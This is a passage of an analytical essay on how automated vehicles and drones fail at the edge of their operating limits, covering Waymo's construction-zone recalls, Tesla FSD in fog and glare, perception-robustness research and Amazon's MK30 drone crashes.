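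According to the description NHTSA published in July, the repaired software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks beforehand and give remote assistance staff more ability to help. It began installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

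Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars and has no final remedy yet.

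*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who dated the three-car entry to 5 November, whereas Waymo's filing lists three on 9 November. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

### Failing to recognise a closure and failing to respect it

According to NHTSA's published account, the June recall had two causes. The software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and it failed to recognise construction zones. A car that does not recognise a closure needs better perception or better advance information, but one that recognises the closure and enters anyway needs its rules ranked differently, as did the cars that drove past school buses to get out of their way.

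Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to recognition alone. For the Bay Area it cites recognition "and/or" ranking, so it is unclear how many of the seven cars recognised the closure. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a point where the lanes merged. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. His account would fit a ranking failure, though a passenger cannot tell what the software had recognised. A closed lane contains no traffic, so software that puts a high priority on keeping clear of merging vehicles may well treat it as the safest place to go.

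Engineers can tell the two causes apart by replaying the recorded drive in simulation with the lane marked as closed in the planning software's input. If the simulated car still enters, the ranking is wrong. If it stays out, the real car probably failed to recognise the closure.

The two faults can also combine. Suppose the software multiplies the penalty for entering a closed lane by the probability that the lane is closed. If the penalty is 100 and the probability is 0.3, the expected penalty for entering is 30, so the car would enter to avoid a merging lorry if staying in its way carried a penalty of 50. At a probability of 0.9, the expected penalty would be 90 and the car would stay out. Better perception or a higher penalty would each prevent this entry, so an engineer could reasonably blame either fault. That may be why Waymo's repair addressed both.

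### Three cars on 9 November

On 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures. The last three entries into closed lanes came three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The DMV also complained that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions taken after May.

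Waymo has not published an explanation, but the type of restriction suggests one. It still allowed the cars on freeways and only reduced how often they would meet a closure. To keep every car out of closed lanes, Waymo would have to know of each closure before the trip, or the car would have to recognise it on the way. Infobae notes that automated cars depend on detailed maps made in advance, which sudden road changes can make outdated, and that cones get moved.

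Advance notices and the cars' own recognition of closures give less protection when both tend to miss the same closures, as some invented figures show. Suppose the fleet's routes would meet 1,000 closures a month, and advance notices let the routing software avoid 95 per cent of them. If the cars recognise 90 per cent of the other 50 in time, they enter five a month. If the closures missing from the notices also tend to be badly marked, the cars might recognise only 60 per cent and enter 20.

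A traffic break like the one on Interstate 280 is an extreme case. Police create it with moving vehicles, so it isn't on any map or marked by cones, and only the car can detect it.

The restriction of 11 November was much broader and much easier to enforce. Waymo's routing software can determine from the map, before a trip starts, whether the route includes a freeway, but it cannot determine as reliably whether someone has just closed a lane there. A broad limit that the company can check therefore protects people better than a narrow one that relies on guesswork. But without freeways, trips take longer and may cost more, and passengers lose all the trips that would have been safe.

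For floods, too, Waymo can either pause service across a city or keep its cars off a list of flood-prone roads. In May, it paused service in six southern cities. A pause keeps the cars out of floods much more reliably than a list does, but it also leaves people without a ride where the streets are merely wet.

### Checking the limits while driving

When the car has no advance information about current conditions, it needs an *ODD monitor*, a program that compares those conditions with the ODD and starts a fallback when they no longer match. The monitor needs a measurement and a threshold for each condition in the ODD. Rainfall is fairly simple to monitor, because a car can estimate it from its sensors or get it from a weather service, but flood depth and lane closures are harder.

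A monitor can fail by missing the condition, raising a false alarm, or detecting the condition too late. A car at 65 mph that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 140 m to stop. If its monitor detects a row of cones across the road at 100 m, the car will still be doing 35 mph when it reaches them, unless it brakes harder or can change lanes.

Engineers traditionally train a separate recognition program for each type of condition, which is slow when an ODD contains hundreds. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models could recognise these conditions without special training. They collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 concepts. Many of the concepts came from ISO's vocabulary for ODDs, and they covered scenery, road markings, signs, weather, and conditions such as signs that are hard to read.

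The researchers first tried different instructions on one model, GPT-4o. In the simplest version, it received all 232 labels in one list. In another, it described the picture, then chose among the eight concepts whose definitions best matched its description. The best version divided the labels among five "experts", including one for weather and one for markings, and had each reason step by step from written definitions before answering. Some of the other methods recognised fewer of the concepts. The team then compared GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

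This method could help with a problem that ordinary monitors handle badly, because an engineer can add a new condition by writing a definition instead of training a network. But the main test says little about how safe such a monitor would be. It measured only *recall*, the share of pictures in which the model named the right concept. A monitor that reported a flood in every picture would have perfect recall for floods and would never let the car drive. (A second test, on street photographs with labelled objects, also counted false detections.)

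The photographs were also easier to interpret than scenes from a real drive. The researchers chose clear examples, mostly in daylight, and left out moving things such as vehicles and pedestrians, so the test did not cover a traffic break. Ten pictures per concept are too few to establish reliability, because a model that gets nine out of ten right could have a true success rate between about 55 and almost 100 per cent. The researchers also told the model it would be penalised for wrong detections, to discourage guessing. That is a questionable choice for a monitor, since a car should slow down for a possible flood before the flood is confirmed.

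Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from a different difficulty, which is that experts often cannot say in advance where the limits lie. Their method derives the limits from records of past operation. Each recorded condition that belongs to the ODD becomes an *anchor*, and a new condition x gets a score from every anchor, close to 1 if it is similar and close to 0 if it is not. The method combines the scores as

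α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) ... (1 − α_N(x))

where α_i(x) is the score from anchor i and N is the number of anchors. The condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

Suppose a car has driven safely in rain of 0, 2 and 4 mm per hour. Let the score from each of these anchors be exp(−z²/2), where z is the difference in mm per hour between the anchor and the current rain, and set the threshold for the combined score at 0.5. The car may drive in rain of 3 mm per hour, which lies between two anchors and has a combined score of 0.85, but not in rain of 6 mm per hour, which scores 0.14.

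Suppose the car gets stranded in rain of 5 mm per hour, which scored 0.61 and so counted as inside the operating limits. The method narrows the range of the nearest anchor, at 4 mm per hour, until rain of 5 mm per hour scores well below the threshold. Rain of 3 mm per hour still passes, with a score of about 0.62.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case. They proved that the narrowing always ends, that the order of the records makes no difference, and that under stated assumptions the learned region approaches the true one in volume as data accumulate. An inspector can also trace each decision to particular records, which is harder with a neural network.

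The threshold comes from a limit on false exclusions, the share of acceptable conditions that the monitor may wrongly reject. This limits needless stops, but not how often the monitor accepts a dangerous condition that nobody has recorded, an error that can put a car in a creek. The records also contain only what somebody chose to measure. If they omit the state of Atlanta's drains, a storm with blocked drains looks the same as one with clear drains, and safe drives when the drains were clear make the storm with blocked drains look acceptable.

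### Who bears the risk of finding the limits

Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands to more complex environments, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. There is a reasonable case for this approach. No company can list every condition beforehand, and a centrally controlled fleet can adopt a new limit within hours, which millions of human drivers cannot. Atlanta's flood also submerged human-driven cars. The San Antonio car was empty, and Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven times its cars entered closed freeway lanes in autumn.

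However, eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had carried a 20 per cent chance of a collision, there would have been about a 9 per cent chance of no collisions in eleven. The entries were also not independent trials under varied conditions, since the cars ran the same software and some entered on the same day.

The objection is that other people bear the risk while Waymo finds out where its limits are. Passengers such as Slade and Knudsen at least chose to get in, but road workers did not choose to share the road with driverless cars. According to Infobae, their associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who usually rely on eye contact with drivers to avoid accidents.

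This objection is stronger for the freeway closures than for the first flood. Cones and ramp signs are ordinary objects that Waymo could have set out in many arrangements on a test track, with no workers behind them. Flash floods are harder to stage, and before San Antonio the company might have argued that it did not know how its software would behave, but it could no longer argue that in Atlanta a month later.

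Deciding when to lift a restriction matters as much as deciding when to impose it. In June, Waymo returned to the freeways nine days after it started installing the repair, and its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. California now requires the company to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. The decision therefore no longer rests with Waymo, which loses money while the restriction lasts, but the DMV has not said publicly how many closures a car must handle correctly or how varied they must be.

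Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. This is a much safer way to learn than carrying passengers without a driver, because the staff can brake for a closure that the software misses. But the workers behind the cones depend on those staff staying alert, as Herzberg depended on Vasquez in Tempe.

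## Fog, glare and Tesla's cameras: requiring a system to know when it cannot see

The Waymo car that ended up in a San Antonio creek had at least detected the water. Fog and glare are harder to handle because they can hide a hazard from a camera without any sign that something is missing. NHTSA has been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024.

FSD relies entirely on cameras to steer, accelerate and brake on ordinary roads. Tesla sells it to car owners as a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system in the sense used so far, and the driver has to watch the road, intervene when necessary and take responsibility for the result. A specification for FSD in fog therefore has to cover both what the cameras must still recognise and what the system must do for the driver when they can't recognise it.

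### Nine crashes and an update

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD after four crashes in which a car with the system switched on had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 2,410,002 vehicles under investigation and describes the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

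On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step required before it can seek a recall, as Malay Mail reported. By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more. The number of vehicles had risen to 3,203,754.

The description of the defect had also changed. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency now suspects that the *degradation detection* software fails to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and fails to warn the driver appropriately. The implied requirement is narrower than the one in 2024, because a car could meet it by warning its driver in good time and then continuing into the fog at full speed.

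In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to give up radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though the effect could have been as little as an earlier alert. The other six would have happened anyway. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. There may also have been more than nine crashes, because Tesla said that limits in its data and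 labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given for dropping radar. He said Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He also said that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cars should be able to drive with cameras and neural networks.

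The first reason has some merit. Radar echoes off bridges and road signs as well as cars, so the software needs a rule for when radar detects an object and the cameras don't. If the radar is usually wrong in such cases, trusting it makes the car brake unnecessarily, and ignoring it may be an improvement.

Tesla can also point to its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, against about 699,000 for the average American car. A fairer comparison is with Teslas driven manually with the active safety features on, which travel about 2.1 million miles between major collisions, so FSD is still ahead by a factor of about 2.5.

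However, such an average can hide a serious weakness in fog. Suppose that one mile in a hundred is foggy and that FSD crashes ten times as often there. If it goes 5.4 million miles between major collisions overall, it goes about 5.9 million in clear conditions and only 590,000 in fog. The fog lowers the overall figure by less than a tenth. Drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather, which removes the hardest miles from its record.

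Jalopnik argues that cars should use radar where they can, because glare, fog and dust have little effect on it. The argument about independent errors in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety supports this, because fog blinds all of a car's cameras at once and adding more of them hardly helps. Radar could also help the car detect when its cameras cannot see. If radar reports a vehicle 90 m ahead where the cameras report an empty lane, the software may be unable to tell which is right, but the disagreement shows that something is wrong. Aircraft carry redundant sensors partly for this reason.

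Tesla has tried to improve the cameras instead. In April 2025 it said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which would eliminate the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, but NHTSA has had to ask for a technical description. Raw readings could well recover detail from a picture that looks washed out, but they cannot recover light that fog has scattered before it reaches the lens. Musk has also conceded that the cameras have difficulty with small, dark animals on grey asphalt at night, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The same report lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's cars.

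One of the documents Tesla gave investigators is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on vision, and has asked for everything connected with it. The contents are not public, and the title alone proves little about what Tesla understood.

### Why a blind camera reports an empty road

A network that detects cars in a picture lists the cars it finds, usually with a confidence score for each. It produces no score for a car it misses, so the list is empty both when the road is empty and when fog hides the only car on it.

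How much an empty list is worth depends on the air. Suppose that, at a given moment, there is a 30 per cent chance of a vehicle within the next 100 m. In clear air the network misses one such vehicle in a hundred, and in thick fog it misses 95. It never reports a vehicle that isn't there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there is a vehicle although the network has found none is

- in clear air, 0.3 × 0.01 / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7), or about 0.4 per cent;
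- in fog, 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7), or about 29 per cent.

In fog, then, the cameras give the car almost no information. If the planning software treats the empty list as it would on a clear day, it underestimates the danger by a factor of about 70.

Fog can be hard to notice in a camera image because it obscures distant objects much more than near ones. Contrast fades with distance d roughly as e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 80 m, a lane marking 10 m away keeps 69 per cent of its contrast, a car at 40 m keeps 22 per cent, and a car at 80 m keeps 5 per cent. An automated car can therefore keep steering smoothly between clear lane lines while the part of the image where a stopped vehicle would appear has turned an even grey, similar to the colour of roads and much of the sky.

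Glare works differently, because it can wipe out one patch of the picture and leave the rest sharp. It also depends on the angle of the sun to the lens, so the driver, sitting elsewhere and perhaps wearing sunglasses, may see clearly and not realise that the camera can't.

A better specification would require the car to look for evidence that it can see. For example, the software could record how far ahead it can detect mapped lane markings, kerbs or signs, and treat the road as empty only up to that distance and as unknown beyond it. This resembles the rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety about taking care where one cannot see far, except that fog, rather than a parked van, blocks the view. The car would drive somewhat more slowly on roads with worn markings, because it would underestimate how far it can see.

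### How early a warning has to come

Take a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). After a warning, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, and then brakes at 7 m/s². The distance to a standstill is

25 × 2.5 + 25²/(2 × 7) = 62.5 + 44.6 ≈ 107 m.

If the visibility is 80 m and the system gives its warning when a stationary car comes into view, the driver starts braking 17.5 m from the car and hits it at 19.5 m/s (70 km/h). A better alert or better recognition of cars at the edge of the fog cannot help, because the warning is already too late when the car appears. The requirement has to refer to the visibility itself. It might say that when the distance at which the system can detect a stationary car falls below the distance the driver needs to take over and stop from the present speed, the system must warn the driver and slow down, whether or not it has detected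 anything.

The same formula gives the highest speed for each visibility. The right-hand column is for a car that brakes by itself half a second after the obstacle comes into view.

| Visibility (m) | Highest speed if the driver must take over (km/h) | Highest speed if the car brakes by itself (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 62 |
| 50 | 51 | 83 |
| 80 | 73 | 109 |
| 150 | 114 | 153 |

These speeds are optimistic because they assume that the road is dry and that the cameras detect a car as soon as it comes within visibility range. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², which is more realistic on a wet road, the 107 m becomes 141 m.

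Fog often comes in banks, so the car may need to react before it reaches one. To enter a bank with 80 m of visibility at the 73 km/h in the table, a driver who brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs about 54 m to slow down, plus 62.5 m to take over, so the system must recognise the bank from about 116 m away. If the car starts slowing by itself as it gives the warning, 54 m is enough.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the quantities such a budget needs, including how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. Each extra second in this chain uses another 25 m. The agency has also asked whether the car brakes or steers before FSD disengages, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

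The 2.5 seconds are an expectation of the driver, in van Lamsweerde's sense. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer cope, or that they needed to intervene. Some of Tesla's public statements would not have helped. The agency's letter lists a post by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and one by the company that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these claims has little reason to be ready to take over. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed this. An alert designed for a takeover in 2.5 seconds would not be suitable for a sleeping driver.

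A system that warns earlier will also raise more false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor for 1 per cent of driving time, and the detector recognises 95 per cent of poor-visibility minutes and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of clear ones. Two thirds of its alerts are then false, and drivers will learn to ignore them. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and how much detection performance it lost by reducing false alarms. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to miss a real warning. When the system is unsure whether visibility is poor, slowing down slightly may be better than either kind of alert, because it gains time without needing the driver's attention.

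### Measuring what a camera must tolerate

"The system must see well in fog" is useless as a requirement because nobody can test it. The agency's wording is not much easier to test. It defines reduced visibility as circumstances that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead, and that the vehicle cannot correct, for instance with wipers or headlights. By this definition, the same mist may count as reduced visibility for one car but not for another, and a car can detect the condition only by detecting its own classification errors.

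*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to quantify such requirements. Its principle is that a change to a picture should not affect the machine's decisions about it if the change does not affect people's.

They need a scale for how much a picture has changed. The setting of an image filter won't do, because brightening a dark picture can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can make it disappear. They use two existing measures of image quality. One, VSNR, determines whether people can see any change at all. The other, VIF, estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives, and equals 1 when nothing is lost. The *visual change* is

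Δ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

They then define two requirements, each with a limit t that comes from an experiment on people.

- *Correctness-preservation*: over all changes with Δ up to t, the machine is right at least as often as on the original pictures.
- *Prediction-preservation*: over all changes with Δ up to t, the machine keeps its original answer at least as often as it does when the pictures have barely changed.

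The second needs no correct labels, since it compares the machine's answers only with each other. It can therefore be tested on a large collection of road pictures without anyone having to label them.

To choose the kinds of change, the researchers compared a checklist of hazards in computer vision with two collections of image filters. They chose eight, including frost, blur, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. About 2,000 people then took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. With 1,000 pairs of pictures for each kind of change and five people for each picture, this produced 80,000 answers. The limit t is the amount of change at which the drop in people's performance becomes statistically significant.

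Some of the limits for ordinary photographs are:

| Change | Limit for being right | Limit for keeping the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still pick out cars when blur had destroyed nearly all the information that VIF measures. The contrast row shows why two requirements are useful. People began to change their answers at 0.28, long before they were wrong more often overall, presumably because some of the changed answers were corrections.

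Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition networks, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The shortfalls varied widely. On pictures with frost, ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.6 to 99.1 per cent correct, about five more mistakes in a thousand pictures. On low-resolution pictures with altered contrast, another network fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent. One network came second of seven for accuracy on compressed pictures but last for consistency, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed its weakness.

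The method has several limitations for use in cars. The experiment tested whether networks could recognise cars in single pictures, not whether they could find them and estimate their distance, and fog was not among the eight changes. The limits also depend on the camera. The one for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61 on the low-resolution pictures, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cars. A poor network can also pass, since each one has to match only its own performance before the change. In one of the paper's small examples, ResNet50 gets a third of the pictures right both before and after a change in brightness, which satisfies correctness-preservation. A manufacturer therefore needs to add a minimum level of performance for clear conditions.

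The most important limitation of Δ for detecting degradation is that it compares a picture with its undamaged original. A test laboratory has both pictures, but a car in fog has only the foggy one, so it cannot use Δ to tell whether it has passed the limit.

### Noise limits for different driving tasks

Later work has moved from naming objects in pictures to planning a path. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of the chipmaker NVIDIA tested Alpamayo R1, a network that uses camera pictures to produce a planned path and a sentence explaining it. They ran it on 1,996 recorded drives, each under eight disturbances (four levels of noise, two of fog, darkening and brightening), for 15,968 tests in all.

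They call a noise level safe if the average error of the planned path grows by less than 15 per cent. Averaged over all drives, the highest safe level was 50. It was also 50 for keeping in lane and following another vehicle, and 70, the highest level they tried, for passing, turning right, stop signals and junctions. For edging to the right round an obstacle it was only 30, though they had just seven such drives.

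They attribute this to the precision each task needs. A traffic light is bright and stays recognisable in a noisy picture, while the gap to a parked van must be judged to within centimetres. A busy scene can therefore be less sensitive to noise than a simple one, so engineers can't use a scene's complexity to guess where a camera will fail first.

Tolerance to noise is also a poor predictor of how bad a failure will be. The researchers sorted the cases in which a disturbance changed the network's explanation into six bands, by how far the path had moved. At stop signals, 11.8 per cent fell into the two worst bands, compared with 2.9 per cent in lane keeping. A car drifts a little when its network loses a lane marking, but it drives on when the network misreads a red light. The researchers want an operational design domain to include the noise limit and the share of severe failures for each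 task. This is sensible, although "severe" means a large change of path, not a collision.

The noise limits are less certain than the severity figures. Over the drives with a classified task, the average error at level 70 was 2.214 m, half a centimetre over the allowance of 2.209 m, and this kept the overall limit at 50. When the researchers resampled the drives, the limit for stop signals reached 70 in only 56 per cent of the samples. The 15 per cent rule also allows more extra error on tasks the network was already worse at. The allowance is 37 cm at stop signals, where the error in clear pictures was 2.47 m, but only 20 cm in lane keeping, where it was 1.31 m. This evidence is too weak to justify relaxing a limit, but good enough to show where tighter ones may be needed.

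Testing each task separately would help with Tesla's problem. NHTSA's files include cases where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, and passing a fog test for lane keeping would not show that FSD can follow another vehicle in fog.

### Estimating uncertainty on the road

Monte Carlo dropout is a common way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty. The software runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. If 11 out of 20 runs find a car, the result is uncertain and the vehicle should be careful.

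This method works best when the car is still faintly visible, because the runs can then give different results. If fog hides the car from the camera completely, all 20 runs may find nothing, and the measured uncertainty is then as low as on an empty road.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, address this by adding information beyond the camera image. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each node, to combine three sources of uncertainty: the object detector's own uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout; how well the training data covered the relevant situations; and current conditions, including rain, fog, lighting and the vehicle's speed. While the car drives, the software enters the current conditions and calculates how far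 it can trust its object detection.

In the earlier example, the car has found no vehicle, and on a clear day the chance that there is one anyway is 0.4 per cent. If a weather service or a humidity sensor puts the chance of thick fog at 20 per cent, the network's average rate of missed vehicles becomes 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 20 per cent, and the chance of an unseen vehicle rises to about 8 per cent. This extra information gives the car good reason to slow down, even though the camera image has not changed.

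Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated their method as a proof of concept for automated parking, with experts supplying many of the initial probabilities. They do not report how often the method would have caught a real failure. One of their fog classes covers visibility from 60 to 244 m. At 25 m/s, a driver who has to take over needs 107 m to stop, so this class includes both conditions in which the car can stop comfortably and conditions in which it will crash. The boundaries between classes should be based on stopping distances at the speeds the car will drive.

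Limits that software learns from data need checking too. The researchers refined theirs with simulated drives, and one resulting rule lets the car drive fast in the rain only when the fog value is below about 2,600. If that value is the visibility in metres, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the rule allows fast driving in thicker fog but not in thinner fog.

Many developers cannot use Monte Carlo dropout. Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that the usual methods require access to a network's internal weights or retraining, and that a carmaker that buys the network from a supplier may have neither option. It can only test the network from outside, measure how much disturbance each task tolerates, and compare road conditions with those limits. Tesla builds its own software, so it cannot cite lack of access as a reason for not using the usual methods.

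### Is human vision the right yardstick?

Musk's argument for cameras and Hu and colleagues' method both use human sight as a standard. The obvious objection is that networks do not see as people do, so a limit that suits people may be meaningless for them.

*Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) provides evidence of this difference between human and machine vision. The experiment cut pictures into blocks and shuffled them. People did worse as the probability of shuffling rose and better with larger blocks, while the networks showed the opposite trend. Fog doesn't shuffle a picture, so the result is weak evidence about driving in fog. But it suggests that we can't identify hard cases for a machine by asking people what they find hard.

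Hu and colleagues use people to decide how much disturbance a machine has to withstand, but they don't assume that machines fail as people do. They test the machine over the whole range, including changes that people cannot see. If it fails on a faint speckle that nobody would notice, it fails the requirement. The method can still miss a kind of disturbance that nobody listed.

The comparison with people may also be too lenient. The participants saw a still picture for a fifth of a second. A driver watches for much longer, and a shape that is invisible in one frame may stand out when it moves against the background. People also crash in fog, partly because they drive too fast in it, and a regulator may want a machine to do better.

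The more serious gap is that "if a human can see it, so should your system" requires nothing when a human can't see the object either. If visibility is 80 m, a system driving at 25 m/s can miss a stationary car 100 m ahead and still meet the standard. A careful driver would slow down in those conditions, which Musk's comparison leaves out. A better standard here would require the car to always be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect a stationary vehicle, whether the detection is done by cameras, radar or a person. Human performance can still set a minimum for recognition within that distance.

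In a supervised car, human sight also matters because the driver is the backup. When glare blinds the camera but not the driver, a timely warning can prevent a crash. In thick fog, the driver may see no further than the camera. Handing over control then takes 2.5 seconds and helps little unless the car has already slowed.

Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, has no driver to take over. The company began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency's investigation of FSD is about warnings to the driver, which would be no use in a Cybercab. The vehicle must itself detect that it cannot see, and then slow down or find somewhere to stop.

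## Amazon's delivery drones and the Ingenuity helicopter: when assumptions about sensors fail

A car can usually stop if its sensors become unreliable, but an aircraft has to keep flying or land, and its software needs to know its height and speed to do either. In 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones fell to the ground because of false height readings, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars, most likely because its software no longer had an accurate estimate of its speed.

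### Two drones that switched off in mid-air

Amazon's MK30 drone has six propellers, flies autonomously, and drops packages from about 13 feet (4 m). On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for it at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m., a drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m) it cut the power to all its propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Nobody was hurt.

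Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents. The drones measured their height with lidar, which falsely indicated that they were already on the ground, so the software stopped the propellers as it would after a normal landing. An update had made the lidar more likely to give false readings in rain.

A lidar pulse's echo returns from the ground 66 m below in 440 nanoseconds, but from a raindrop 30 cm below the sensor in two. Software that counts only strong echoes ignores raindrops but may miss dark, wet asphalt, while counting weak echoes too picks up both the asphalt and the rain. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update increased the lidar's sensitivity, which fits this explanation, though Amazon has declined to describe how its height sensing works.

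Whether it was raining is disputed. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. A copy of the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain. It lists the weather as good enough for visual flight, which is possible in light rain. The false altitude reading and the software update are therefore well established, while rain is a plausible trigger that the official finding does not confirm.

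To prepare for rain, Amazon's engineers submerged spinning motors and sprayed the drone with water from several angles, according to the company, which also said that no single point of failure could cause a loss of control. Such tests can show that water does not damage the drone, but they may not reveal an altimeter that registers rain as the ground. Amazon also ran them during development, before the update.

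### How software decides that an aircraft has landed

Software has to infer that an aircraft has landed from measurements such as height or weight on the legs, because no sensor detects landing directly. It can miss a real landing or register one that hasn't happened. The Airbus at Warsaw was on the runway, but its computers held back the spoilers because they required weight on both main legs. The MK30s' software required too little evidence of landing and treated the drones as landed while they were still in the air.

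For a drone, falsely detecting a landing is much more dangerous than missing a real one. If the software misses a landing, the propellers keep spinning on the pad, which endangers only someone standing close by. If it registers a landing at 66 m, the drone falls and may kill someone. The software should therefore require much more evidence to stop the propellers than to keep them turning.

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. In Oregon, two working switches would have overridden the lidar. This check could still fail if one switch stuck while the lidar was wrong, or if mud jammed both switches.

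Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg suggests that Amazon may have wanted to reduce cost and weight, or may no longer have needed the switches because the MK30, unlike the MK27, is not meant to be able to land in customers' gardens. But the MK30 still lands at its base after every delivery, and wherever it can in an emergency.

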